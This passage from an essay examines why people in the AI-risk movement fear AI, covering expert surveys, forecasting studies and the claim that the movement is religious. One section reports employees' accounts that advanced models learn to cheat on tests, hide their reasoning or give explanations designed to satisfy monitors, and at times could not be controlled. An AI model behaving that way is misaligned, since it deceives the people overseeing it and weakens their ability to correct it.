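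Christiano also gave reasons that a listener could check. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably, and by November they did about 40%. In September he had put the chance of sustained acceleration in AI research at 50%, and he had since raised it to about two thirds, with low confidence. People who hold a belief to show that they belong to a group do not normally revise it after looking at test results.

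But he was worried long before he saw any of these results. He helped found AI Impacts in 2014, when no AI system could write a decent paragraph. The recent evidence seems to have changed his mind more about timing than about whether there was a danger. The movement's founders were also afraid before there were any secret models to see. Closeness to the technology may still explain why more people at the companies have come to share the fear.

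Outsiders also have trouble checking the evidence held inside AI companies. Christiano complained that the companies have the most important information. He said three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results.

### What employees told Axios in November

On 24 November Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, these people worried mainly that rewarding models for passing tests can teach them to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or offer explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the companies could fix this, while others wanted them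 to stop training new models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that during some tests staff found it difficult, and at times impossible, to control the systems.

Two dozen people are a small part of the workforce, and frightened employees have more reason than contented ones to call a journalist. Inc. Russia points out that outsiders can't judge how serious the threats are while the models stay secret. It also reports that some of the sources think executives underestimate the risk, which seems to conflict with Marks' claim that concern rises with seniority. Both could be true if senior researchers are more worried than executives.

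The timing of the rise in worry is better evidence of its cause than the number of people who worry. Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, wrote that attitudes among the people he knew at the companies began to shift in June, and he attributed this to more persistent models and growing abilities in internal tests. Christiano called the previous three to six months extremely alarming, and the source who spoke to Axios in August dated a change to the Hugging Face break-in. Employees saw new things between May and August while their friends stayed much the same. Social pressure explains a steady level of fear in a group better than it explains a rise just after an accident.

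Pressure could still affect who speaks. If Coxon was right that executives were already afraid in private, some of the apparent rise in fear came from people becoming more willing to admit it, as each person who spoke made it easier for the next. Distinguishing new fear from new openness would take confidential polls of the same employees before and after the summer.

### Hearing the argument early

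Members have a second explanation for the clustering, which also applies to the years before any model was frightening. They say that good discussion of the subject long spread through a small network. A machine learning researcher who became worried in 2015 rarely told colleagues, because the idea sounded like science fiction and might have seemed an attack on their work. Researchers also remembered earlier periods when the field had lost its funding after they promised too much, so ambitious talk about the future was frowned on. A researcher in Pittsburgh might know only an oversimplified version of the argument that an equally able researcher in Berkeley could hear in full over dinner.

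This explanation accounts for Oxford much better than closeness to the technology does, because Oxford had philosophers who knew the argument but no leading AI company. It also suggests that the researchers who ignored the argument were as susceptible to their colleagues' influence as the people who accepted it, since social pressure works against the belief when someone stays quiet about a danger to avoid seeming odd.

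The explanation has become less useful over time, though, because anyone with a phone can now hear the argument. If researchers were calm mainly because good discussion was lacking, their opinions should now be moving towards the movement's, wherever they live.

### Why closeness might produce doubt instead

Sociologists, by contrast, expect the people who work closest to a technology to be more uncertain about it, an idea O'Donovan and colleagues cite in their study of AI researchers. A well-known example comes from Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles in the 1980s. The engineers who produced the missiles' accuracy figures knew how many judgements had gone into them, and had doubts. Officials who relied on the missiles but hadn't built them were more confident. Opponents of the missiles, who were far from the work, were also doubtful. MacKenzie called the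 dip in uncertainty among the officials the certainty trough.

This suggests that in AI, the most confident predictions of paradise or extinction will come from investors, journalists and enthusiasts, and that engineers will be less sure of either. Karanam, who worked on the same survey, contrasts the headlines about frightened insiders with the "very different story" that more than 4,000 researchers gave. But most of those researchers do not work at the few companies with the strongest models, and they answered in the summer of 2024, two years before the accidents.

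People can also be both uncertain and afraid. An engineer who has no idea whether a system will obey its makers may put the chance of catastrophe at 10% for that reason, while someone who is sure the system is a harmless tool will put it at zero. Christiano told his audience that he had no model to produce a number, and that any figure was somebody's subjective opinion. He sounds like MacKenzie's engineers, yet he is among the most worried people in the field.

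People who work on a technology also have an interest in its success. Tech Brew (2025), describing an earlier report on the survey, noted that industry researchers were more willing than the British public to let companies train on any publicly available data (25% against 20%), while academics largely agreed with the public. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. In the survey's other results, they were also more likely to name existential risk as their greatest worry. Believing that AI will be very powerful seems to raise both hope and fear, and a researcher's job may influence which is stronger.

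### Three ways to get the same pattern

Everyone in this dispute accepts that members of the movement are more worried than other people. They disagree about the order of events. Members may have joined because the arguments persuaded them, or they may have come to believe because they joined. Three processes would each fill the group with believers:

- Persuasion: a person hears the argument → believes it → joins.
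- Selection: a person is already inclined to believe → joins, while doubters stay away or leave.
- Social pressure: a person joins → wants to fit in → believes.

Suppose a town has 1,000 programmers, and 100 of them belong to a group that worries about AI. Eighty of the 100 members believe AI may kill everyone, compared with 90 of the other 900 programmers, or 10%. Persuasion could explain this gap if a lecture convinced 170 programmers and 80 of them then joined, along with 20 people who just liked the company. Selection could explain it without anyone changing their mind, if the same 170 people had expected machines to be dangerous since childhood and 80 of them joined. Social pressure could explain it if all 100 members joined for the free food, ten of them already believed AI might kill everyone, the same share as elsewhere, and 70 more came to believe it over the following year.

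The poll gives 80% and 10% in every case. To tell the cases apart, the pollster would need to know what members believed on the day they joined. Even that would not be quite enough, because people can keep learning after they join. A newcomer who reads fifty papers in her first year and becomes more worried may have responded to the papers, her new friends, or both.

### What experts know and what they fear

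Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked whether AI experts who dismiss the danger have encountered the arguments for it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew four ideas from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about the risk.

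Many of the experts hardly knew the safety ideas, such as instrumental convergence, the step in the extinction argument where systems with very different goals all gather resources. Field writes in his summary that only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but his more detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the rest knew a little about it.

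The least worried experts tended to know these ideas least well. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research rather than from rejecting it.

He may be right, but his figures fit the other explanations equally well. People who are already afraid of AI have a reason to read about AI safety, so the fear may have come before the knowledge. The safety terms are also the movement's own vocabulary, which people pick up from its forums and friendships as well as from its arguments. One of the four, coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The correlation between knowing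 about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was also modest, at −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the differences in the other.

Two of Field's results are evidence against the idea that being close to the technology makes people fear it. The most worried experts knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. And on a scale from 1 to 5, people working in industry agreed more strongly than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27), while safety researchers mostly disagreed (1.57). But judging from the percentages and averages, the survey included only 14 people from industry and seven or eight safety researchers, and most of those safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. An engineer in industry may also never have seen a leading company's unreleased model.

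The survey contained a small experiment, which is better suited to questions of cause. Software randomly assigned each expert one of four short passages to read: one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of alignment, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, an older warning about technology in general, or a magazine article that avoided the subject. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the four changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

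Five minutes of reading converted few experts. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't test the effect of spending a month with the arguments, as most members have.

### Sempere on who writes the arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that the selection of arguments can mislead even people who judge them honestly. In a 2023 essay that he called a "highly personal skepticism braindump", he wrote that a small and clever community had spent years producing arguments that AI was an existential risk, while no similar community had put the same effort into arguments against it.

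Suppose ten bright people spend an afternoon considering whether AI could cause human extinction. Three find the danger convincing and spend the next ten years improving the case for it, while the other seven go back to their jobs. A student who later looks into the subject will find thirty years of work by those who were convinced and only seven afternoons of thought by those who weren't. Even if she is persuaded entirely by what she reads and has no wish to please anyone, this selection may still skew her view.

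The philosophy of religion shows the same pattern. In a 2009 survey, about 72% of specialists accepted or leaned towards the existence of God, compared with about 15% of philosophers in general. The specialists know the arguments best, but believers are also much more likely to choose the subject.

Sempere's argument explains how a weak case could look strong, but it doesn't establish whether this case is weak. The same selection happens in every field that studies a danger, including those where the danger proved real. Few people who thought smoking was harmless spent their careers studying lung cancer, except those whom tobacco companies paid. His argument is also somewhat weaker than it was before 2023. Well-known scientists have since written at length against the extinction argument, donors have offered prizes for criticism, and companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars have good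 reason to pay for a convincing rebuttal.

### An evening at Harvard

*Roots of Disagreement* and similar projects study whether argument can change the minds of people who have already taken sides. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke to a more ordinary audience at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI might kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising the main counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers from the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event.

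The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unhindered, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject had the largest average increase, 12 points, and none of them lowered their estimate. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

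At least some people, then, can become more worried within about an hour, without joining anything and without anybody knowing what they answered, so ordinary social pressure had little chance to work. However, Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and no comparison group heard a different talk. People may also have given the answers that seemed expected. Another 40 took only the survey before the talk, and if unimpressed people were more likely to skip the second survey, the results would exaggerate the effect. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasted.

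Before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate was already around 50%, compared with the 5% that AI Impacts had found among AI researchers. The questions differed slightly, but much of the gap must come from who chooses to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By this measure, selection accounted for far more of the audience's worry than persuasion did. Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about the risk were also no more worried than those who had heard little, contrary to what Field's explanation would predict.

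### Worried and sceptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament on existential risks had left worried and sceptical participants about as far apart as they began. In 2023 the institute tried a more intensive approach, which *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* described the following year. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments, talking and looking for the source of their disagreement. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried participants.

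At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. After eight weeks, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The two groups understood each other better, but the worried group's median estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

These results count against the view that people reject the argument only because they haven't heard it properly, since the sceptics were clever, well informed and paid to listen. They count equally against the view that the worried believe only because no one in their circle disagrees with them. The worried participants spent two months with people who did disagree, and lowered their estimate by only a fifth. Neither result shows how the participants first reached their opinions. By 2023 they had all held them for some time, and presumably they still saw the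 same friends during the study.

The project found that the sceptics and the worried group disagreed mainly about how quickly the world can change, and how much evidence one should demand before accepting that it will. They had similar expectations for the next few years, and both thought very powerful AI likely by the end of the century. The sceptics put the chance that AI would lead to extinction or a great fall in human well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group. People may have held their assumptions about change and evidence long before hearing of AI risk, which suggests that the movement attracts people of a certain temperament.

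The participants also looked for events that would change their minds. The most useful question they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that would have closed only a small part of the gap. A later study by the institute checked the short-term predictions from its earlier tournament and found that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But the people most worried about extinction had not been more accurate overall than the least worried.

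Asking the same 22 people again after the accidents of 2026 would be easy and informative. If evidence drives people's views, the sceptics should have raised their estimates of the risk by now, even though they have no friends in the movement to influence them.

### A study that could decide it

None of this evidence tracks people's beliefs from before they joined. A fellowship such as MATS could fill this gap. It turns away most of its applicants, and many of those just below the cutoff must be nearly as good as those just above it. If it filled its last places by lottery from these borderline applicants, those admitted and those rejected would differ only by chance at first, and any larger difference in their beliefs later would come from taking part.

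Outside researchers would ask every applicant for a p(doom) before the decision, and promise that the programme would never see it. They would ask again after six months, a year and three years, and would make a particular effort to find people who had left the field. They would also offer the fellowship's reading list to the rejected applicants, and record how much of it each person read. The three processes predict different results:

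| Process | p(doom) when applying | Accepted, a year later | Rejected, but read the same material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | moderate | higher | equally high |
| Selection | already high | little change | little change |
| Social pressure | moderate | higher | little change |

The study would need about 390 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference, if individual estimates typically differ from the average by 25 points. Asking everyone for their estimates beforehand as well would reduce this to about 140 per group, if the early answers predicted the later ones well (a correlation of 0.8). Several years of borderline applicants might provide enough people.

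Applicants to a demanding fellowship have probably made up their minds already, so an introductory course would be a better place to study changes of belief. Organisers could randomly assign beginners to read about AI risk on their own, to read about it in a friendly weekly group, or to join an equally friendly group reading about pandemics. If those who read about AI risk on their own became as worried as those who read about it in a group, meeting others would have added little. If the pandemic readers also became more worried about AI, perhaps because the organisers and older members were worried, the arguments in the AI readings could hardly be the reason.

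Neither design would test whether seeing unreleased models makes people afraid. The companies could test this, since they often give staff access to a new model in stages. If they chose the order at random and polled everyone confidentially each week, they could learn within a month whether the employees who had used the model were more frightened than those still waiting for it.

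## The claim that the movement treats its quest as sacred

Many critics think the movement's members now hold their fear of AI as a faith. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, goes further than most, calling the ideas behind the race to build AI a more influential religion than most in the world today (Religion News Service, *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, May 2026).

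Critics who describe the movement in religious terms may mean that its story about AI resembles religious stories about the end of the world. They may mean that the group gives its members what a congregation gives, such as friends, a purpose and rules for living. Or they may mean that members treat preventing extinction as sacred, so that they no longer weigh it against anything else. Each of these can occur without the others. A disaster film can tell such a story without creating a congregation, a rowing club can take over its members' lives without any doctrine, and most parents would refuse to put a price on their child. Scholars have collected a good deal of evidence about the movement's story, some about what the group gives its members, and very little about whether members treat preventing extinction as sacred.

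### What "sacred" means

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim defined religion in 1912 without mentioning gods. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Émile Durkheim*, he called it a system of beliefs and practices about "things set apart and forbidden", which unites the people who share them into one moral community. He thought groups other than churches could have such things too. *Sociocultural Systems*, a teaching page on social theory, quotes his remark that the French revolutionaries set up a cycle of holidays to keep their principles young. So members can't answer the charge just by pointing out that few of them believe in God. In the 2016 LessWrong census, 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views.

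Under Durkheim's definition, signs that a group treats something as sacred would include things it forbids, gatherings that renew members' commitment, and anger at members who break the rules. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later made this anger measurable. Tetlock (2003) proposed that people feel moral outrage when they discover that others in their community have compromised a sacred value. In one of his experiments, people read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for an operation to save a boy's life or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy.

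Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky in its early years. Hanson (2023), in *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same*, lists 68 features that people associate with sacred things and sorts them into seven themes. He accepts Durkheim's view that the sacred binds groups together. People usually think in detail about what is close to them and in vague, general terms about what is far away, so he finds it puzzling that they think vaguely about sacred things, which matter to them more than anything.

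Hanson's solution is that a group needs its members to see the sacred thing in the same way. Suppose one member of a family falls ill. She thinks about side effects, costs and whether the surgeon is any good, while her healthy relatives think only that health is precious, so they can easily disagree. If she also thinks about her treatment in the abstract, they all agree, although she may choose a worse treatment. *Sacredness as Unity Induced Abstraction* says that Americans treat medicine this way. They trust doctors without asking about their incentives or track records, and reduce many kinds of health to being alive or dead. The country spends 18% of its national income on medicine, although he thinks the last part of that spending does almost nothing for health, a view that many health economists would dispute.

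If Hanson is right, a group that holds something sacred will refuse to trade it for ordinary goods, rely on feeling instead of calculation, sort things into sharp categories, and trust its "priests" to supervise themselves. These behaviors are common. In *Beware Sacred Cows*, he reports polls comparing how sacred people find 16 areas of life. Religion came fifth, behind family and friends, sex and birth, nature, and education.

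### What the scholars of AI and religion studied

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, did the best-known work on the story. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared popular science books about robots with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. For a later book of the same title, he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devoted users of Second Life, an online virtual world.

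Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019) divides the belief Geraci found into four parts. Believers hold that the mind is separate from the body and is what matters; that people are unhappy in this world because their brains learn slowly and their bodies die; that a glorious new world of computation will replace this one; and that people will enter it by copying their minds into machines. The belief closely matches ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation, even including a period of paradise on Earth before the final transformation.

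But Geraci drew this belief mainly from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to the machines. A mother who fears that AI will kill her children does not object to having a body. Geraci's parallel fits the hopes some of the movement's founders held as young transhumanists much better than the fear they became known for. Other scholars have criticised the parallel on different grounds. Syed Mustafa Ali, who contributed to the same symposium, objects that Geraci leaves out the history of race and colonialism.

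The symposium began as a conference in 2018 on the lawn of a house in Bedford, England. The house had belonged to the Panacea Society, a religious group that believed the Garden of Eden had been there. Its founder, Mabel Barltrop, declared herself the daughter of God in 1919, and her followers, most of them wealthy single women and widows, bought houses nearby to be close to her. Hardly anything except religion could explain this cluster. Members of the AI-risk movement have also moved house to be near one another, but most of them could give a job or a grant as a reason.

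In 2016 the anthropologist Beth Singler observed a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, which about 60 people attended on the busier day. She also followed discussions on LessWrong without joining in. She found hope at the conference and despair on the forum. According to Geraci and Robinson's summary, she argues that both stem from anxiety. Singler suggests that people feel this anxiety when they meet a mind where they don't expect one. At a session for newcomers, she said that the organisers' search for one supreme ethical rule sounded like talk about God, and they strongly denied it.

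Her conference was mainly about abolishing suffering, so it is better evidence about related movements than about the AI-risk movement itself. When she discussed LessWrong, she concentrated on one episode, Roko's Basilisk. In 2010 a user called Roko argued that a future AI trying to do as much good as possible might torture anyone who had known it could exist and hadn't helped to create it. Yudkowsky removed the post and banned discussion of the idea, saying that it had done psychological harm to some readers. At the time, several users compared the idea to what they had heard about hell in Sunday school.

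Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same episode. He calls the Basilisk a larger and more influential "belief community" than Way of the Future, a church for worshipping AI that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded, closed in 2021 and revived two years later. But a ban and some frightened readers don't amount to a community of believers, and many people know the Basilisk only as a joke.

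Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who believes the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity are the same thing. Epstein argues that humans evolved religious habits to cope with their fear of death, and that technologists have fallen back on these habits without noticing. His examples support this for Cannon and Levandowski, but less so for Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop anyone from building the kind of AI that Levandowski hoped to worship.

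The best evidence about congregations comes from the sociologist Carolyn Chen, who interviewed more than a hundred people in Silicon Valley for *Work Pray Code* (2022). She found that many of them got from their employers the friendship and sense of purpose that earlier generations got from a church, and that companies encouraged this because it made people work harder. Her findings fit the shared houses and offices of Berkeley and engineers who never think about extinction equally well. Isaac Barnes May discusses her book in Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025). He adds that the companies she studied had no coherent doctrine, and he thinks beliefs about AI have since supplied one.

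Durkheim distinguished religion from magic by saying that a religion has a church, whose members share a life, whereas a magician has clients, who may never meet. The many LessWrong readers who never go to a meetup are closer to clients. The few hundred people who live, work and raise children together in Berkeley fit his idea of a church much better.

### Mission, texts, gatherings and conversions

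Members of the movement believe they are trying to save everyone alive, and some also hope for a paradise. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan told Religion News Service that many advocates of AI safety expect AI to be able either to kill everyone or to let people live for ever with everything they need. Anyone who expects either outcome soon is a millenarian in the usual scholarly sense.

Thelot goes further and fits the movement into a six-step plot. The world is corrupt, a prophet gives a warning, a time of suffering follows, humanity's survival becomes uncertain, a higher power steps in, and utopia begins. In the AI version, the higher power is the researcher who works out how to make the machine share human values.

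The plot is loose enough to fit a film about an asteroid, one of Thelot's own examples. It also differs from the movement's beliefs in an important way. In the Book of Revelation the faithful come through the disaster and receive their reward, but if AI causes human extinction, nobody comes through, including the people who gave the warning. Thelot writes that both religious believers and AI doomers see the cataclysm as necessary for paradise, but members of the movement want to prevent the disaster, and some would happily give up the paradise as well. Most also give odds. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen, while a prophet would usually announce that it will. Yudkowsky, who is close to certain, fits the role better.

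Nearly everyone in the movement knows certain books and essays, including Yudkowsky's early posts, the 660,000-word Harry Potter story he wrote to teach people to reason, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. May calls this a canon, "much like a religion". But members criticize these texts, much as biologists all know *On the Origin of Species* and correct Darwin whenever they need to. Readers post objections directly below Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong, and researchers freely say that *Superintelligence* is out of date because Bostrom wrote it before anyone had built a large language model.

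The movement's gatherings provide stronger evidence, especially the Secular Solstice, which tells us more than the festivals and training courses at Lighthaven. Rationalists in several cities hold a Solstice every December. People sing together while the organisers gradually put out the lights, listen to speeches about death and the dangers facing humanity, and then see the lights come back. The event is clearly a ritual, because Raymond Arnold, who started it in New York in 2011, set out to design one.

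Another ritual fits Durkheim's idea of the sacred even more closely. On 26 September rationalists remember Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. In 2019 the staff of LessWrong marked the day by sending 125 users a code that would shut down the site's front page, to see whether everyone could be trusted not to use it. Nobody did. The next year they sent out 270 codes, and one user entered his after someone posing as the organisers sent him a message. The front page was set apart and forbidden, since users with codes could shut it down but were not supposed to. But members evidently disagreed about how seriously to take the ritual, as some were upset and others thought it had only ever been a game.

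Hanson warned his readers early on against the pleasure of sharing a belief with friends when most people reject it, in a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2008). He called the feeling "EVIL" and told them to learn to be horrified by it. Caplan asked whether Hanson, a preacher's son, should therefore stop holding meet-ups for the blog's readers around the world.

Some members also tell conversion stories. John Sherman, the video producer from Baltimore, traces his new career to one magazine article. The philosopher Émile Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, took up transhumanism because it filled "a religion-shaped hole", and now claims to be an "ardent apostate". That history may help Torres recognise a faith sooner, or it may lead Torres to see one where none exists. People also tend to remember and retell the dramatic cases. The shift in opinion after Nate Soares'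 talk at Harvard was modest, and probably too small to count as a conversion.

### Trade-offs and founders

If members held the task sacred, they would be shocked by anyone who weighed it against ordinary goods. Effective altruists rank AI risk against malaria and factory farming as part of their work, and they argue about the ranking in public. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the movement's largest donors, also spend heavily on global health. Tetlock, who showed how much people hate putting a price on sacred things, later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute. Open Philanthropy then paid the institute to estimate the probability of human extinction.

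Calculation can lead people to act much as devotion would, though. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if Earth remains habitable for long enough, at least 10^16 people could live on it. Reducing the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, would then save 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives on average, which is a hundred million. Nothing a charity does today could save as many. A person who accepts this calculation will act as if the task could never be traded off against anything else.

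If a project turned out to increase the risk, people who were following the arithmetic would change course, whereas people who held the task sacred would resent being asked whether it did. There is some evidence that members do question the arithmetic. In 2007 Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if refused. Multiplying the tiny chance that he is telling the truth by the number of victims seems to show that one should pay. Yudkowsky thought this was absurd and treated it as an unsolved problem for anyone who reasons this way. Rationalists still use the name he gave it, Pascal's mugging, as a warning.

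The question "What's your p(doom)?" is harder to classify. Answering it means giving a number, which Hanson says people avoid when something is sacred. But the question also reduces every possible future to doom or no doom, much as he says Americans reduce health to being alive or dead. A person could give the number from a distance, without having thought about any particular way that AI might kill people. Katja Grace gave a very wide range at her own dinner party, which at least suggests that she had noticed the difficulty.

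Tetlock's test of outrage gives a clearer result. If preventing extinction were sacred, members would normally refuse to associate with people who build AI. Some do condemn them fiercely, but Brennan, who knows the Bay Area scene well, told Religion News Service about regularly going to parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct", and found this very weird. This is one member's impression, but anyone could check it by asking employees of AI companies how many friends in the movement they have lost.

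Yudkowsky has at times had the authority of a religious leader, and Epstein calls him "a kind of prophetic hero". For about five years he enforced a taboo on his own forum against discussing the Basilisk, and most users went along with it.

They were much less obedient about larger matters. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks, on the blog they shared, about whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought it very unlikely, and Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as a book. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, posted a long case against giving money to that institute on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded, and it became one of the forum's most upvoted posts. In 2022 Paul Christiano posted a list there of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, which was just as popular. Neither Karnofsky nor Christiano lost standing for his criticism.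 But both, like Hanson, were already well known, and a newcomer might get a colder reception.

### Accelerationists and the campaign against the bomb

In *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), Farrell compares the quarrel over AI to a religious schism with a cult on each side. He begins with Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who wanted people to worship progress, with Isaac Newton as chief saint and a 21-member Council of Newton in charge. Saint-Simon's followers soon split into feuding sects.

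Farrell finds the modern creed in Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which contains the words "we believe" 113 times. Andreessen also lists "patron saints", starting with the online persona of Guillaume Verdon, whose effective accelerationism is a self-described "meta-religion". Some of this is a joke, and a manifesto is supposed to sound like a creed. Farrell was also writing a polemic, and wanted both sides to stop taking attention from everyone else. But Andreessen was apparently serious when he wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths and was a form of murder. People talk this way when they consider a trade-off forbidden, and they do the same when they give a p(doom) of exactly zero, which no calculation could produce.

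A fairer comparison is with a movement that nobody regards as a religion, such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in Britain in 1958, which also wanted to prevent a technological catastrophe. Its first chairman was a canon of St Paul's Cathedral, so it is an imperfect control. But its first president was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, one of the country's best-known unbelievers, and the bombs its supporters feared were real. The table adds facts about the wider anti-nuclear movement.

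| Sign | AI-risk movement | Accelerationists | Anti-nuclear movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving mission | Prevent extinction, and for some members reach paradise | Spread intelligence through the universe | Prevent nuclear war |
| Founding texts | Yudkowsky's essays, *Superintelligence* | Andreessen's manifesto | Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) |
| Gatherings | Secular Solstice, Petrov Day | Nightclub parties | Easter marches to or from the Aldermaston weapons laboratory, Hiroshima Day |
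| Conversion stories | Sherman and the article in *Time* | Little evidence | Joseph Rotblat, who left the atomic bomb project in 1944 |
| Refusal of trade-offs | Mixed, with much open calculation | Strong in the manifesto | Strong among those who rejected the bomb whatever its military value |
| Deference to founders | Mixed | Verdon blocked a member who mocked a group joke | Weak, since Russell resigned in 1960 after a quarrel over tactics |

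The campaigners against nuclear weapons had nearly all the features critics point to in the AI-risk movement, including a badge that people still recognise. They were less willing to accept trade-offs than the AI-risk movement is, because many would have given up Britain's bombs even if the Soviet Union had kept its own. Accelerationists have a stronger creed than either group but fewer rituals.

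The AI-risk movement still differs from the anti-nuclear campaign in one way. The anti-nuclear campaigners mostly wanted ordinary life to continue, while some members of the AI-risk movement hope that machines will abolish death. Most accelerationists hope for something equally grand, and Torres' TESCREAL theory is based on this shared hope. The hope does resemble a religious one, but a person can give it up and still fear extinction from AI.

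### Religion, or any committed cause?

May applies a legal test for religion from a 1979 case about Transcendental Meditation. The American judge Arlin Adams asked whether a set of beliefs deals with ultimate questions, is comprehensive, and has outward signs such as ceremonies and clergy. May thinks that effective altruism and rationalism pass. To argue that they deal with ultimate questions, he relies largely on the idea that we live in a computer simulation, which Bostrom made famous. He uses the same idea to argue that their beliefs are comprehensive. He admits that the requirement for ceremonies and clergy is the hardest to satisfy, but he mentions the pledge to give away 10% of one's income, the same share as a tithe.

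His case depends too much on the simulation. People can fear AI without believing in it, and many members do. Adams himself wrote that the Big Bang theory is not a religious idea, even though it answers an ultimate question, because it answers only one. The argument that AI could cause extinction is similar. It doesn't explain why the universe exists, how to treat one's parents or what happens after death. In 1981 the same court applied Adams' questions to MOVE and decided that it was not a religion, although members of the Philadelphia group lived together and followed their founder's teachings even on what to eat.

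May's practical advice is better than his argument for it. He wants officials to listen to members of the movement as they would to Quakers on war or Catholics on medical ethics, knowing the beliefs they start from. He complains that when Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on a *New York Times* podcast, the host introduced him as an AI researcher and didn't mention effective altruism. Mentioning it would have left listeners better informed. But they would also benefit from knowing that a guest owns shares in an AI company, so the case for disclosure doesn't depend on comparing the movement to a religion.

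Ordinary politics shows the same signs. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* gives the example of American conservatives who shun other Republicans as "Republicans in Name Only" for lacking loyalty. A shared mission, texts, gatherings and outrage seem to mark any group of people who care a great deal about something. This fits Durkheim's view that every society produces sacred things. Critics who use the word "religion" to suggest that a belief is foolish can't rely on his definition, because their own causes would probably meet it too.

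Effective altruists have themselves compared their movement to a religion, somewhat ruefully. They take pledges, give a tenth of their income, often keep special diets, and travel to large meetings to discuss how to be good. Others in the movement reply that almost any community does such things, and that religions are just the communities people know best. They also point out that believers who wait for a god think they know what the god wants, whereas members of the movement are afraid because nobody knows what a superintelligent machine would want.

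Brennan concedes more, saying of the dislike between rationalists and Andreessen that "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran". But Brennan also thinks it is misleading to group Andreessen with the rationalists, because Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did.

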